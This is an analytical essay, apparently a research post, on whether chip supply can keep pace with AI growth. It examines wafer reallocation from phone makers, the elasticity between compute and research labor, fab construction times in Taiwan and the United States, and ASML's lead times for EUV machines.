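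In a discussion about mines under *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader pointed out that it takes more than a decade to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years to plan the mine and get permits, and 2.6 years to build it. One of the authors asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how much faster it would go if crews worked day and night with ten times the money. The author added that even if a mine always took three years, robots could still double every year, as long as builders started enough mines to have eight times as many at the end of each three-year cycle.

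If fabs took three years to build, chipmakers would have to start seven new ones for every existing one at the beginning of the cycle. ASML and its suppliers would have to expand even earlier to have the machines ready. That is possible in principle, but it would take the kind of huge advance commitment that Epoch AI expects investors to refuse. Leading-edge fabs also cost more than mines, which the author noted are relatively cheap.

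Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked Binder about chips. One thought leading-edge chip production might well be the main bottleneck, since doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult, but still expected fairly fast industrial growth overall. Binder answered that chips would be a small part of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity at the same time. He was also skeptical that chips would delay the transition, but he hadn't investigated this in detail and admitted that his broad industry categories might hide a chip bottleneck.

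The reader replied that everything depends on whether massive spending can scale up a complex industry with long lead times. The limit might not appear until the fourth doubling, when output would be 16 times as high. Another reader thought production of older kinds of chips could expand quickly but EUV lithography might not.

On AI chips, the skeptical reader has the better argument. If chips are a small share of all capital, the economy can probably afford to build more capacity, but that doesn't mean ASML's suppliers could turn the money into machines fast enough. Binder's data are poorly suited to settling this because they describe US industry as if the country were a closed economy, while most of the leading-edge supply chain is abroad.

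Suppose that ordinary industry doubled its output every year while ASML's output of EUV machines doubled every three years. After six years, ordinary industry would produce 64 times as much as at the start, and ASML four times as much. That gap would make lithography very profitable, and a great deal of AI research would go into closing it. Davidson and his coauthors expect that research to succeed, but their calculations don't show how long it would take.

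## The view that computing power can grow without new fabs

Even if lithography machines stay scarce, AI companies can get more computing power without new fabs. They can outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, get more computation out of each wafer, make fuller use of the chips in data centers, and write software that needs fewer operations.

### Where recent growth came from

The 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales of AI compute comes from more wafers and better chips, and separating the two requires knowing how many wafers the fabs processed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates wafer output from TSMC's revenue. For the 3 to 5 nanometer processes that AI chips use, its figures add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, or about 1.5 times as many.

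Most of these wafers become chips for phones, PCs and networks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 percent of them in 2024 and 2025. If their share was the same in both years, the growth splits up as follows:

2.5 (compute sold) ≈ 1.5 (wafers of all kinds) × 1 (AI's share of them) × 1.6 (compute per wafer)

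By 2025, AI companies had hardly begun to take wafers from anyone else. Slightly more than half of the growth came from better chips and the rest from additional wafers, most of them made with capacity that TSMC had invested in earlier.

The split is rough. Epoch AI assumes a fixed price per wafer, so if TSMC raised its prices, it made fewer wafers than estimated here. The factor of 1.6 for compute per wafer is what remains after dividing. It matches the long-run trend in performance per chip, which Epoch AI also puts at about 1.6 times per year since 2015, but chips have also become larger. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s but contains two large processor dies where an H100 has one, so each B200 die provides only about 1.25 times the compute of an H100 die. Higher yields and the retirement of weaker designs may explain the rest of the gain per wafer. If they don't, AI's share of wafers rose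 after all.

Chips have also become faster by using fewer bits in each calculation. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to go lower. Future gains have to come mostly from denser transistors and better designs, and automated engineering might speed up progress on both.

Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies, are a more recent example. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the second, while their total compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average TPU therefore improved by about a fifth, from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, and most of the doubling came from shipping more chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping a new model, the TPU 8i,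 in its fiscal third quarter, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

Nobody can build and fill a fab in three months, so the wafers for the additional TPUs must have come from TSMC's existing lines. This shows how quickly one customer's supply can grow when it gets a larger allocation. But this was only one quarter, and deliveries are uneven. If TPU compute doubled every quarter, it would grow 16-fold in a year, and other customers would soon have no wafers left to give up.

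### Wafers from phones and PCs

Processor wafers were the easiest input to AI chips to get more of in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging that year, but only about 12 percent of its 3 to 5 nanometer wafers. Designers could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for wafers, but they had to wait for new production lines to get more memory.

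That slack is disappearing because nearly all the main AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process family, N3. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI will take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They count networking chips and the general-purpose processors in AI servers as well as accelerators, so their shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. If N3 still makes up 37 percent of all 3 to 5 nanometer wafers, as it did in 2025, then AI's N3 wafers alone are about 22 percent of that total in 2026, nearly double AI's share a year earlier.

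The table shows how much AI companies could expand by taking every remaining wafer if total output stayed constant. The last column assumes that compute sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and compute per wafer 1.6-fold, so AI needs about 1.6 times as many wafers each year.

| Pool of wafers | AI's share | Possible increase in AI's wafers | Time until none are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3–5 nm wafers, 2025 | about 12% | 8-fold | about 4½ years |
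| N3 wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7-fold | about 1 year |
| N3 wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2-fold | about 4 months |

Reallocation therefore runs out around the end of 2027 for the process that the newest AI chips use. AI companies could keep taking 5-nanometer wafers for another year or two, but the resulting chips would do less computation per wafer and per watt.

Phones are the largest remaining source of N3 wafers, at 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving 5 percent of these to AI would allow about 300,000 more TPU v7s, and moving 25 percent would allow about 1.5 million. At the same rate, all 437,000 wafers would yield about 6 million. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* equates one TPU v7 to about 2.3 H100s, so the phone industry's entire N3 supply would add nearly 14 million H100-equivalents.

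This is about as much as all the AI compute sold in 2025. But if sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, it amounts to only about five months of growth, and AI companies can take the wafers only once. The estimate may be somewhat low, because the same article's figures for Nvidia's Rubin imply only about six chips per wafer, although a wafer yields dozens of dies and each Rubin needs two large ones.

TSMC has good reasons to favor AI customers. AI chips bring in more money because they are larger and need more complex packaging, and orders for them account for most of TSMC's growth. Phone sales are also weakening, partly because AI has driven up the price of memory. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and to move some process steps to other fabs to free up capacity. They still don't expect TSMC to meet demand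 for the next two years, because it has no cleanroom space left for more machines.

Part of this reallocation still depends on new capacity. Phone makers are leaving N3 partly because they had always planned to move to N2, the next generation, which TSMC makes on newer lines. If those lines opened late, phone makers would have more reason to keep their N3 wafers. Phone makers may also compete harder for later generations. SemiAnalysis expects phones to skip A16, which TSMC designed mainly for large computing chips, but forecasts that Apple will take 67 percent of A14, the process after A16.

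Chips made on wafers diverted from phone makers also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chiam and colleagues estimate that if consumer device shipments fell by a quarter, they would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times with the generation arriving in 2026, so the same wafers would cover only 20 to 27 percent of HBM demand. A drop of 10 to 15 percent in shipments is more likely, and memory makers have probably planned for it already.

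### Chips already in use, and the software on them

Jason Li estimated for Epoch AI that capacity for running AI agents (agentic inference) grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Memory and links between chips account for the difference, a factor of about 1.8.

An agent produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chips have to read much of the model from memory, so their arithmetic units often wait for data. A chip with faster memory can therefore serve more agents even if its peak arithmetic speed is unchanged. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a finding from March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips had grown 4.1 times per year.

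Not all of the factor of 1.8 is growth without new factories. Better links between chips may need few extra wafers, but more memory per chip requires more HBM. The leading designers spent about $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and two-thirds of the increase went to HBM. Some of the gain in inference therefore came from memory plants, which take years to expand, as processor fabs do.

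A single company can also increase its computing power by taking a larger share of the chips already in data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, while its power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Compute grew 4.4 times and power 3.2 times, so more efficient chips contributed a factor of only about 1.4.

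OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents were only 11 to 14 percent of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide. If the world stopped adding chips and OpenAI kept growing fourfold a year, it would be using all of them in about a year and a half. Its rivals also want those chips, so it would run short sooner. Josh You of Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their shares rapidly over the next few years, after which he thinks further scaling would require a transformation of the economy.

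The second International AI Safety Report judged that chip constraints are unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling before 2030. This is more plausible because leading companies have room to increase their share of total compute. But the judgment concerns a few very large models, which could keep growing for some time even if growth in total compute slowed.

Better software lets the same chips do more, but H100-equivalents don't measure that improvement. For example, AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithmic improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent. For training, that is worth about as much as 1 percent more chips, and it is available immediately. The gain is tiny compared with yearly growth of 150 percent in compute sales, though many such gains could add up.

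Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. It predicts that the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. It suggests these users may not be worse off, because small models are improving fast enough to catch up quickly with today's best. Software can therefore make up for a shortage of chips when the aim is to provide an existing ability to more people. It is less clear that software alone can produce better AI, since the research required also uses chips.

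### Whether AI research needs more chips

AI researchers spend a large part of their computing budget on experiments. If automated research produces a hundred times as many ideas but the number of chips for testing them stays the same, progress might speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily compute can replace researchers. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only about 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

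Now suppose that AI gives this lab 100 times as much research labor with no additional compute for experiments. If the two inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the standard formula is:

research effort = (½ × compute^a + ½ × labor^a)^(1/a), where a = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 2, a is ½. The square root of 100 is 10, so research effort is (½ + 5)², or about 30. With σ = 0.5, a is −1, and research effort is 1 ÷ (½ + 1/200), or just under 2.

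| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers can only double the lab's research effort. The software loop could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones much easier to find. In that case, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion in software progress, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, acceleration is much more plausible, though it still depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

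Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. σ is high if companies use much more compute per staff member when compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

The main model estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. The alternative model, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model, gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

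The models give different results because they price compute differently, either per unit or per full-size experiment. Per unit, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending from staff to compute, as one would expect if the two are substitutes. But the compute needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If compute halves in price while the largest model needs eight times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs four times as much. By that measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if researchers can't replace experiments.

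Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You later found that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. The exact ratio doesn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it changed over the decade.

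The assumption is especially problematic for the alternative model. Because research compute is calculated as a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments is the same every year by construction. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this model's estimate could be badly off.

The main model has somewhat better data, but its result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labor and compute weak complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 reverses the conclusion. With data only from 2020 onward, the estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. They also point out that accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the result if the main model were right, but it changed the result completely.

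Later work has not settled the matter. In November 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho argued in an essay for Epoch AI that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve the evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on how a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI progress, but its own model leaves out that shortage and focuses on when AI can take over the tasks that only human researchers can do.

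*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labor, data, and the compute for training models and running AI researchers. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a lab with a fixed supply has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. This makes the problem harder than in the worked example, where the additional labor was free.

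AI might still get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If people can predict how a full-size model will behave from tests a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand informative tests with the computing power of one full-size run. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, as long as this ability stays fixed, it doesn't affect whether progress takes off. But AI researchers may be better at such predictions than people are. If they could use tests a tenth the size of the ones people need, a lab could run ten times as many on the chips it already has.

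## How long a fab takes to build, and why

Once AI companies have taken the wafers that phone makers now use, a large increase in leading-edge chip production requires new fabs. Estimates of how long a fab takes to build range from about a year and a half to seven years, mostly because they cover different parts of the project.

Differences in build times between countries help show which delays AI could shorten. Concrete hardens and wafers move through a production line about as fast in Arizona as in Taiwan. If a fab takes twice as long in one place, most of the extra time must come from something else, such as permits, working hours or inexperience.

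### From an empty site to full output

A chipmaker first has to find a site with enough water and electricity. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The company then designs the building and applies for permits.

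Construction crews lay the foundations, put up the shell and install the power, plumbing and air systems for the cleanroom. Before any production machine moves in, the chipmaker checks that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, according to the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*. Many machines then take hours or days to install and tune, but an EUV machine takes three to four months, judging by the Samsung engineer's figures. A large fab may hold 2,000 machines with about 50 connections each, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest, so crews must make about 100,000.

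Next comes qualification, in which engineers run test wafers until the line makes good chips reliably, and then the ramp to full output.

Some of this work can overlap. Architects keep working on details after construction starts, and crews install new machines at one end of a cleanroom while earlier ones already process wafers. But a company can't install machines before the air is clean, or qualify a line before it has at least one working machine for every step.

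The construction company Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, has compared how long all this takes in different regions. Its clock starts with permits and design and stops when the fab can start processing wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown in months:

| Region | Permits and design | Construction starts in month | Construction | Total |
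|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6–13 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| United States | 14–20 | 14 | 24 | 38 |

Construction starts after the shortest time in each range for permits and design, so the rest of the permit and design work apparently happens during construction. If the ranges instead mean that some projects wait longer for permits, the totals are best cases.

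Exyte doesn't divide construction any further. For a rough division, suppose that the first machines take four months, like an EUV machine, and that the shell and the cleanroom share the rest equally. After installation, it can take up to a year to qualify the lines and increase output, according to a Nikkei report summarized in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). The Samsung engineer allows one to two years for raising yield at a leading-edge fab, which includes qualification. In months, that gives:

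| Phase | Taiwan | United States | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, permits and early design | 6 | 14 | – |
| Foundations and shell | 4–5 | 10 | Permits, but not the full design |
| Cleanroom and utilities | 4–5 | 10 | The shell |
| Installing the first machines | 4 | 4 | Stable, clean air |
| Qualification | 6–12 | 6–12 | A machine for every step |
| Rest of the ramp | 6–12 | 6–12 | More machines and better yield |
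| Total | 31–43 | 50–62 | |

A fab takes about three years from the decision to build to full output in Taiwan, and four to five years in the United States. This matches the common estimate of three to five years. Exyte's figure of 19 months for Taiwan is shorter because it leaves out qualification and the production ramp.

The longest figure comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." His figure includes the research behind a new process, so it doesn't apply to another fab for a process that already works, such as the three 3-nanometer fabs TSMC is adding in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

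### What 635 fabs have in common

VerWey's policy brief has the broadest data on past projects. He used the World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to find 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or just under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

Japan built fabs fastest, averaging 584 days, followed by South Korea (620), Taiwan (654), Europe and the Middle East (690), China (701), the Americas (736) and Southeast Asia (781). The slowest region took only a third longer than the fastest, a much smaller gap than in Exyte's figures. One reason is that VerWey counts from the start of construction, which leaves out the time for permits and design, and that time varies widely between countries. Another is that he averaged over 30 years, and the gap between Taiwan and the United States opened late in that period.

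US fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s. In Taiwan, the average rose from 610 to 642 days between the same decades. Greater complexity is probably not the main reason US fabs became slower to build, because Taiwan slowed down much less while building some of the most complex fabs in the world.

VerWey also looked at fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month. The 32 in China took 655 days to build on average, slightly less than the average for all Chinese fabs. The few in Taiwan averaged 731 days, about two and a half months more than the average there. Very large fabs therefore take little or no extra time to build, presumably because more crews can work on them at once.

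The data have several weaknesses for estimating how fast leading-edge capacity could grow. They mix advanced fabs with fabs for much older chips. They leave out expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often use to add capacity. They measure the time to first production rather than to full output. VerWey counted only fabs that were producing by December 2020, so slow projects begun in the few years before then are missing, and the averages for the 2010s are probably too low.

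Even so, VerWey's figures are fairly consistent with Exyte's. His averages for the 2010s are 30 months in the United States and 21 in Taiwan, six to eight months longer than Exyte's construction times. Exyte measures up to the point when a fab can start processing wafers, while VerWey measures up to production, so qualification could account for the difference. The two sets of figures conflict on Southeast Asia, which is slowest in VerWey's data but second fastest in Exyte's, which are more recent and cover only Singapore and Malaysia.

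VerWey's title attributes the American slowdown to permits, but his construction times are weak evidence for that. They start when a company breaks ground, so they exclude any wait for permits it needed before then. American Affairs uses the same kind of data to argue that the Clean Air Act is the main cause, so its argument has the same weakness. Permits can still cause delays during construction, for example when a company changes its equipment and needs a new approval. Inexperience may also have contributed, since the number of new US fabs fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, which gave American builders less practice. China built 75 fabs in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell from 747 to 675 days.

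### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Phoenix site is a good test because the same company is building several fabs there in a row and also building in Taiwan. Most of the dates come from TSMC's announcements, and dates after 2026 are plans or estimates.

| Arizona fab | Construction began | Production machines move in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | April 2021 | – | late 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | before early 2024 | late 2026 | second half of 2027 |
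| Third (2 nm) | April 2025 | September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest (estimate) |

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started construction 11 months later, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*. The fab took another three and a half years to reach volume production, about twice as long as Taiwan's average in the 2010s. Yields there are comparable to those at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

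The second fab will take at least as long as the first. TSMC originally planned to open it by 2026. In early 2024, with the shell already under construction, TSMC's chairman said that the opening would slip by a year or two and that the company hadn't decided which technology to use, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*. NIST, a US government agency, later published a schedule with TSMC's federal subsidy that put the opening in 2028.

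In January 2026, Wei moved the start of mass production at TSMC's second Arizona fab up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged TSMC to hurry (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). TSMC had finished construction in 2025, but machines weren't due to start arriving until the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Crews need some of the time in between to fit out the interior. But if customers can bring production forward by several months just by asking, the previous date wasn't the fastest possible.

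Other companies have waited for reasons unrelated to construction. Samsung delayed a fab in Texas because it hadn't received its subsidy, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. Averages of past projects include such waits, so they overstate how long a fab has to take when the owner is in a hurry.

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in April 2025, a year ahead of plan and, according to Wccftech, within hours of receiving its permit. Chen reports that the first machines will arrive in September 2027, 29 months after groundbreaking. (A January 2026 report said they would arrive that year, but Chen's date is later and more specific.) At the second fab, TSMC expects about nine months to a year between the first machines and volume production. If the third fab takes as long, it will start volume production in the second half of 2028 or slightly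 earlier, more than three years after groundbreaking.

These dates don't fit well with reports that TSMC has learned to build much faster abroad. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that TSMC has cut the time for an overseas fab from about six quarters to four or five. No Arizona fab has gone from groundbreaking to its first production machines that quickly, so the figure must cover only part of the work. In June 2025, New Electronics reported in *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* that the company was aiming to cut construction to two years. The third fab's current schedule is five months longer than that, even if the two years run only until machines arrive.

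The improvement is clearer in the time before construction starts. TSMC was applying for a permit for its fourth fab in January 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*, and had begun to prepare the site by July. On July 16 it announced another $100 billion of investment, which includes the site's fifth phase, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Construction of that phase began in early December, as AppleInsider reported in *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). That was less than five months after the announcement, compared with 11 months for the first fab. By the time of the announcement, TSMC already had land, suppliers and working relationships with local officials, and it had probably started on permits.

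A proper comparison would need a TSMC fab in Taiwan with equally detailed dates. The closest case is a 3-nanometer fab in Tainan. In April 2026, Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was adding this fab and would start volume production there in the first half of 2027, at most 14 months later. Production would therefore start earlier than at the second Arizona fab, whose building was complete before Wei's announcement. But the Tainan fab joins an existing cluster, and Wei didn't say when construction had started, so TSMC may well have used a building that was already under way. Exyte's example of a very large fab in Taiwan, which an American company built in about 20 months, is a safer guide.

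TSMC introduces each new process in Taiwan, close to its researchers, and moves it abroad only after it is stable, as its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, explained in The Korea Times' *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026). Engineers in Arizona therefore start with a process that others have already debugged, which ought to shorten qualification. Difficult physics is thus less likely to explain why the Arizona fabs have taken so long. The "physical constraints" Huang named on expansion there were construction workers and infrastructure.

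TSMC builds many fabs at once despite long lead times. In July 2026 it had 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs under way or planned in Taiwan for the next several years. VerWey counted 27 new fabs in Taiwan in the 2010s, including all kinds of fabs and all companies.

### Permits, working hours and experience

Exyte's figures show where the 19-month gap between Taiwan and the United States arises. American crews break ground eight months later and then take 11 months longer to build:

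38 − 19 = (14 − 6) + (24 − 13) = 8 + 11

The eight months come from permits and design. A US fab needs approvals from federal, state and local authorities. VerWey cites a 2017 White House report that found Clean Air Act permits took 12 to 18 months for some large projects. The Environmental Protection Agency has since set itself a goal of six months.

VerWey also reports that full environmental impact statements under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, but few fabs have to wait that long. NEPA applies only when the federal government is substantially involved, for example by paying a subsidy. Even then, as CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* explains, an agency may exempt a type of project or decide after a shorter assessment that a full statement isn't necessary. According to MacGillivray's *When Green and Growth Compete*, a law of October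 2024 exempted subsidized fabs from these reviews. After the law passed, Exyte's US figure was still 38 months, so NEPA probably wasn't the main cause of the delay.

Governments can save time by approving changes and preparing sites in advance, without changing how much a fab may emit. An Intel fab in Oregon had a flexible air permit, which limited its total emissions and let the company change equipment freely as long as it stayed under the limit. Intel made 150 to 200 changes that would otherwise have needed separate approvals, and saved hundreds of business days. Singapore provides industrial plots with power and roads before a chipmaker arrives.

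The other 11 months come from slower construction, which Exyte attributes to differences in working hours and experience. Crews in Taiwan work around the clock, unlike American crews. Suppose an American site is active 12 hours a day, six days a week, which is 72 of the week's 168 hours. If all the work could continue at the same pace through nights and Sundays, 24 months of construction would shrink to about 10. Construction in Taiwan takes 13 months, so longer hours could explain the whole difference, even if people work somewhat more slowly at night.

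Experience probably explains part of the gap too. Herbert Blaschitz, the Exyte executive who presented the figures, said that Taiwanese drawings contain half the detail of Western ones because builders there do the same work every day and don't need the rest. He also praised Taiwan's suppliers. His figures don't separate the effect of experience from that of working hours. He didn't explain how Exyte chose the projects, and the company sells fab construction and planning. But VerWey's independent data from the 2010s show a nine-month gap between Taiwan and the United States after groundbreaking, close to Exyte's 11.

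American fabs could therefore reach their first wafers in half the time by using methods that Taiwan already uses. These methods require more people working on site at night and faster decisions by the authorities, but no new technology.

### The time that would remain

Even Taiwan's 19 months is longer than physically necessary. A company with a standard design and a permitted site could break ground the day it decided to build, saving the first six months. Of the remaining 13 months, about six are spent letting concrete harden, letting dust settle and installing an EUV machine. The rest is assembly work, and its length depends on how many people can work at once and how often they have to wait or redo something.

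A reasonable guess is that a very well-run project could cut construction to about 10 months. Qualification would then require at least two passes of wafers through the line, one to find faults and one to check the corrections. At about three months per pass, that adds about six months. Another six months for the rest of the ramp may be optimistic, but it is within the range of current practice.

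| Months from the decision to build | United States today | Taiwan today | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wafers | 38 | 19 | 10 |
| Volume production | 44–50 | 25–31 | 16 |
| Full output | 50–62 | 31–43 | 22 |

The minimum build time assumes current construction methods and enough workers, machines and money. It could be shorter if crews could assemble large sections elsewhere and bolt them together on site, or longer if a new process proved hard to qualify.

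AI planning could help most before construction. Designing a fab is mostly cognitive work, and so is preparing a permit application. Trinity Consultants' *Permitting the future* describes companies that announce fabs before they have started on permits and then scramble to catch up. Faster reviews, it argues, require rapid rounds of dispersion modeling, which predicts how emissions spread through the air. AI could run such models and revise the application within hours. (Trinity sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to stress how much of it there is.)

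Authorities could use AI as well. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* reports that in 2022, local administrators in Malta, New York, were processing the permits for a GlobalFoundries fab from a makeshift trailer office. But officials must be willing to rely on the AI's results, and the public needs time to read a proposal and object to it. AI can't shorten that time unless lawmakers change the rules. Cutting permitting time in the United States from 14 months to Taiwan's six seems plausible without loosening environmental standards, though it depends on the authorities as much as on the AI.

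AI could help crews avoid mistakes during construction. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning," in which engineers test a detailed digital model of the fab before they build it. Crews have 100,000 connections to make, so a model that shows where two pipes need the same space could prevent a lot of rework. AI could also give inexperienced American crews some of the knowledge that Taiwanese crews have from practice. But AI alone can't do physical work at night, so the part of the gap with Taiwan that comes from working hours would remain until companies hired more shifts or used robots.

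The Samsung engineer puts construction at 18 to 38 months, which almost matches Exyte's totals, although Exyte's also include permits and design. His estimate that AI would save three to six months is plausible for Taiwan, where a fab would then take 13 to 16 months to reach its first wafers. For the United States it looks too low, because permits and design alone add eight months of delay. If AI removed those eight months and a quarter of the construction time, an American fab would take 24 months instead of 38.

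At that pace, the building would no longer always be the slowest part of the project. A chipmaker that broke ground and ordered its EUV machines on the same day could finish a cleanroom in Taiwan in nine months, and would then wait three to nine months more for ASML to deliver the machines.

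## How fast lithography machines can be supplied

Only ASML makes EUV machines, so the growth of leading-edge chip capacity depends on how many it builds and how many wafers each one can process.

### How an EUV machine works and how long it takes to build

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so it can print finer patterns than the 193-nanometer deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in the best machines of the previous type. To make EUV light, the machine shoots droplets of molten tin through a vacuum, around 50,000 a second, and hits each one twice with a powerful laser. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV.

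Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A stronger light source therefore lets the machine process more wafers per hour. The light reflects off the mask, and more mirrors shrink the mask's pattern and project it onto the wafer. The mask and wafer sit on stages that have to stay aligned to within a few nanometers while moving at high speed.

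ASML depends on outside suppliers for some of the parts that are hardest to make. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and nobody else can make them to the same standard. Trumpf, also in Germany, makes the laser. ASML assembles the machine in a clean-room cabin, aligns and tests it, and takes it apart for shipping. Its engineers then reassemble and tune it in the customer's fab.

| Stage | Time |
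|---|---|
| From order to start of assembly | at least 7 months |
| Assembly and testing at ASML | about 5 months |
| Installation in the fab | 3–4 months |
| From order to working machine | at least 15 months |

The five months come from TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, which also reports that machines are delivered more than a year after they are ordered. The other seven months or more include making the parts and waiting for a free place in ASML's schedule, which may take up much of that time when demand is high.

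ASML and Zeiss seem to have needed between six months and a year to recover from a forecast that was too low. In 2025, ASML told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, than chipmakers turned out to want. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said on the July 2026 earnings call that output was weak in the first half of the year as a result and that ASML expected to make up for it in the second half, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). EUV mirrors are harder to make than the lenses in immersion machines, so Zeiss would probably take at least as long to deliver more of them after an unexpected jump in EUV orders.

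### Shipments and plans

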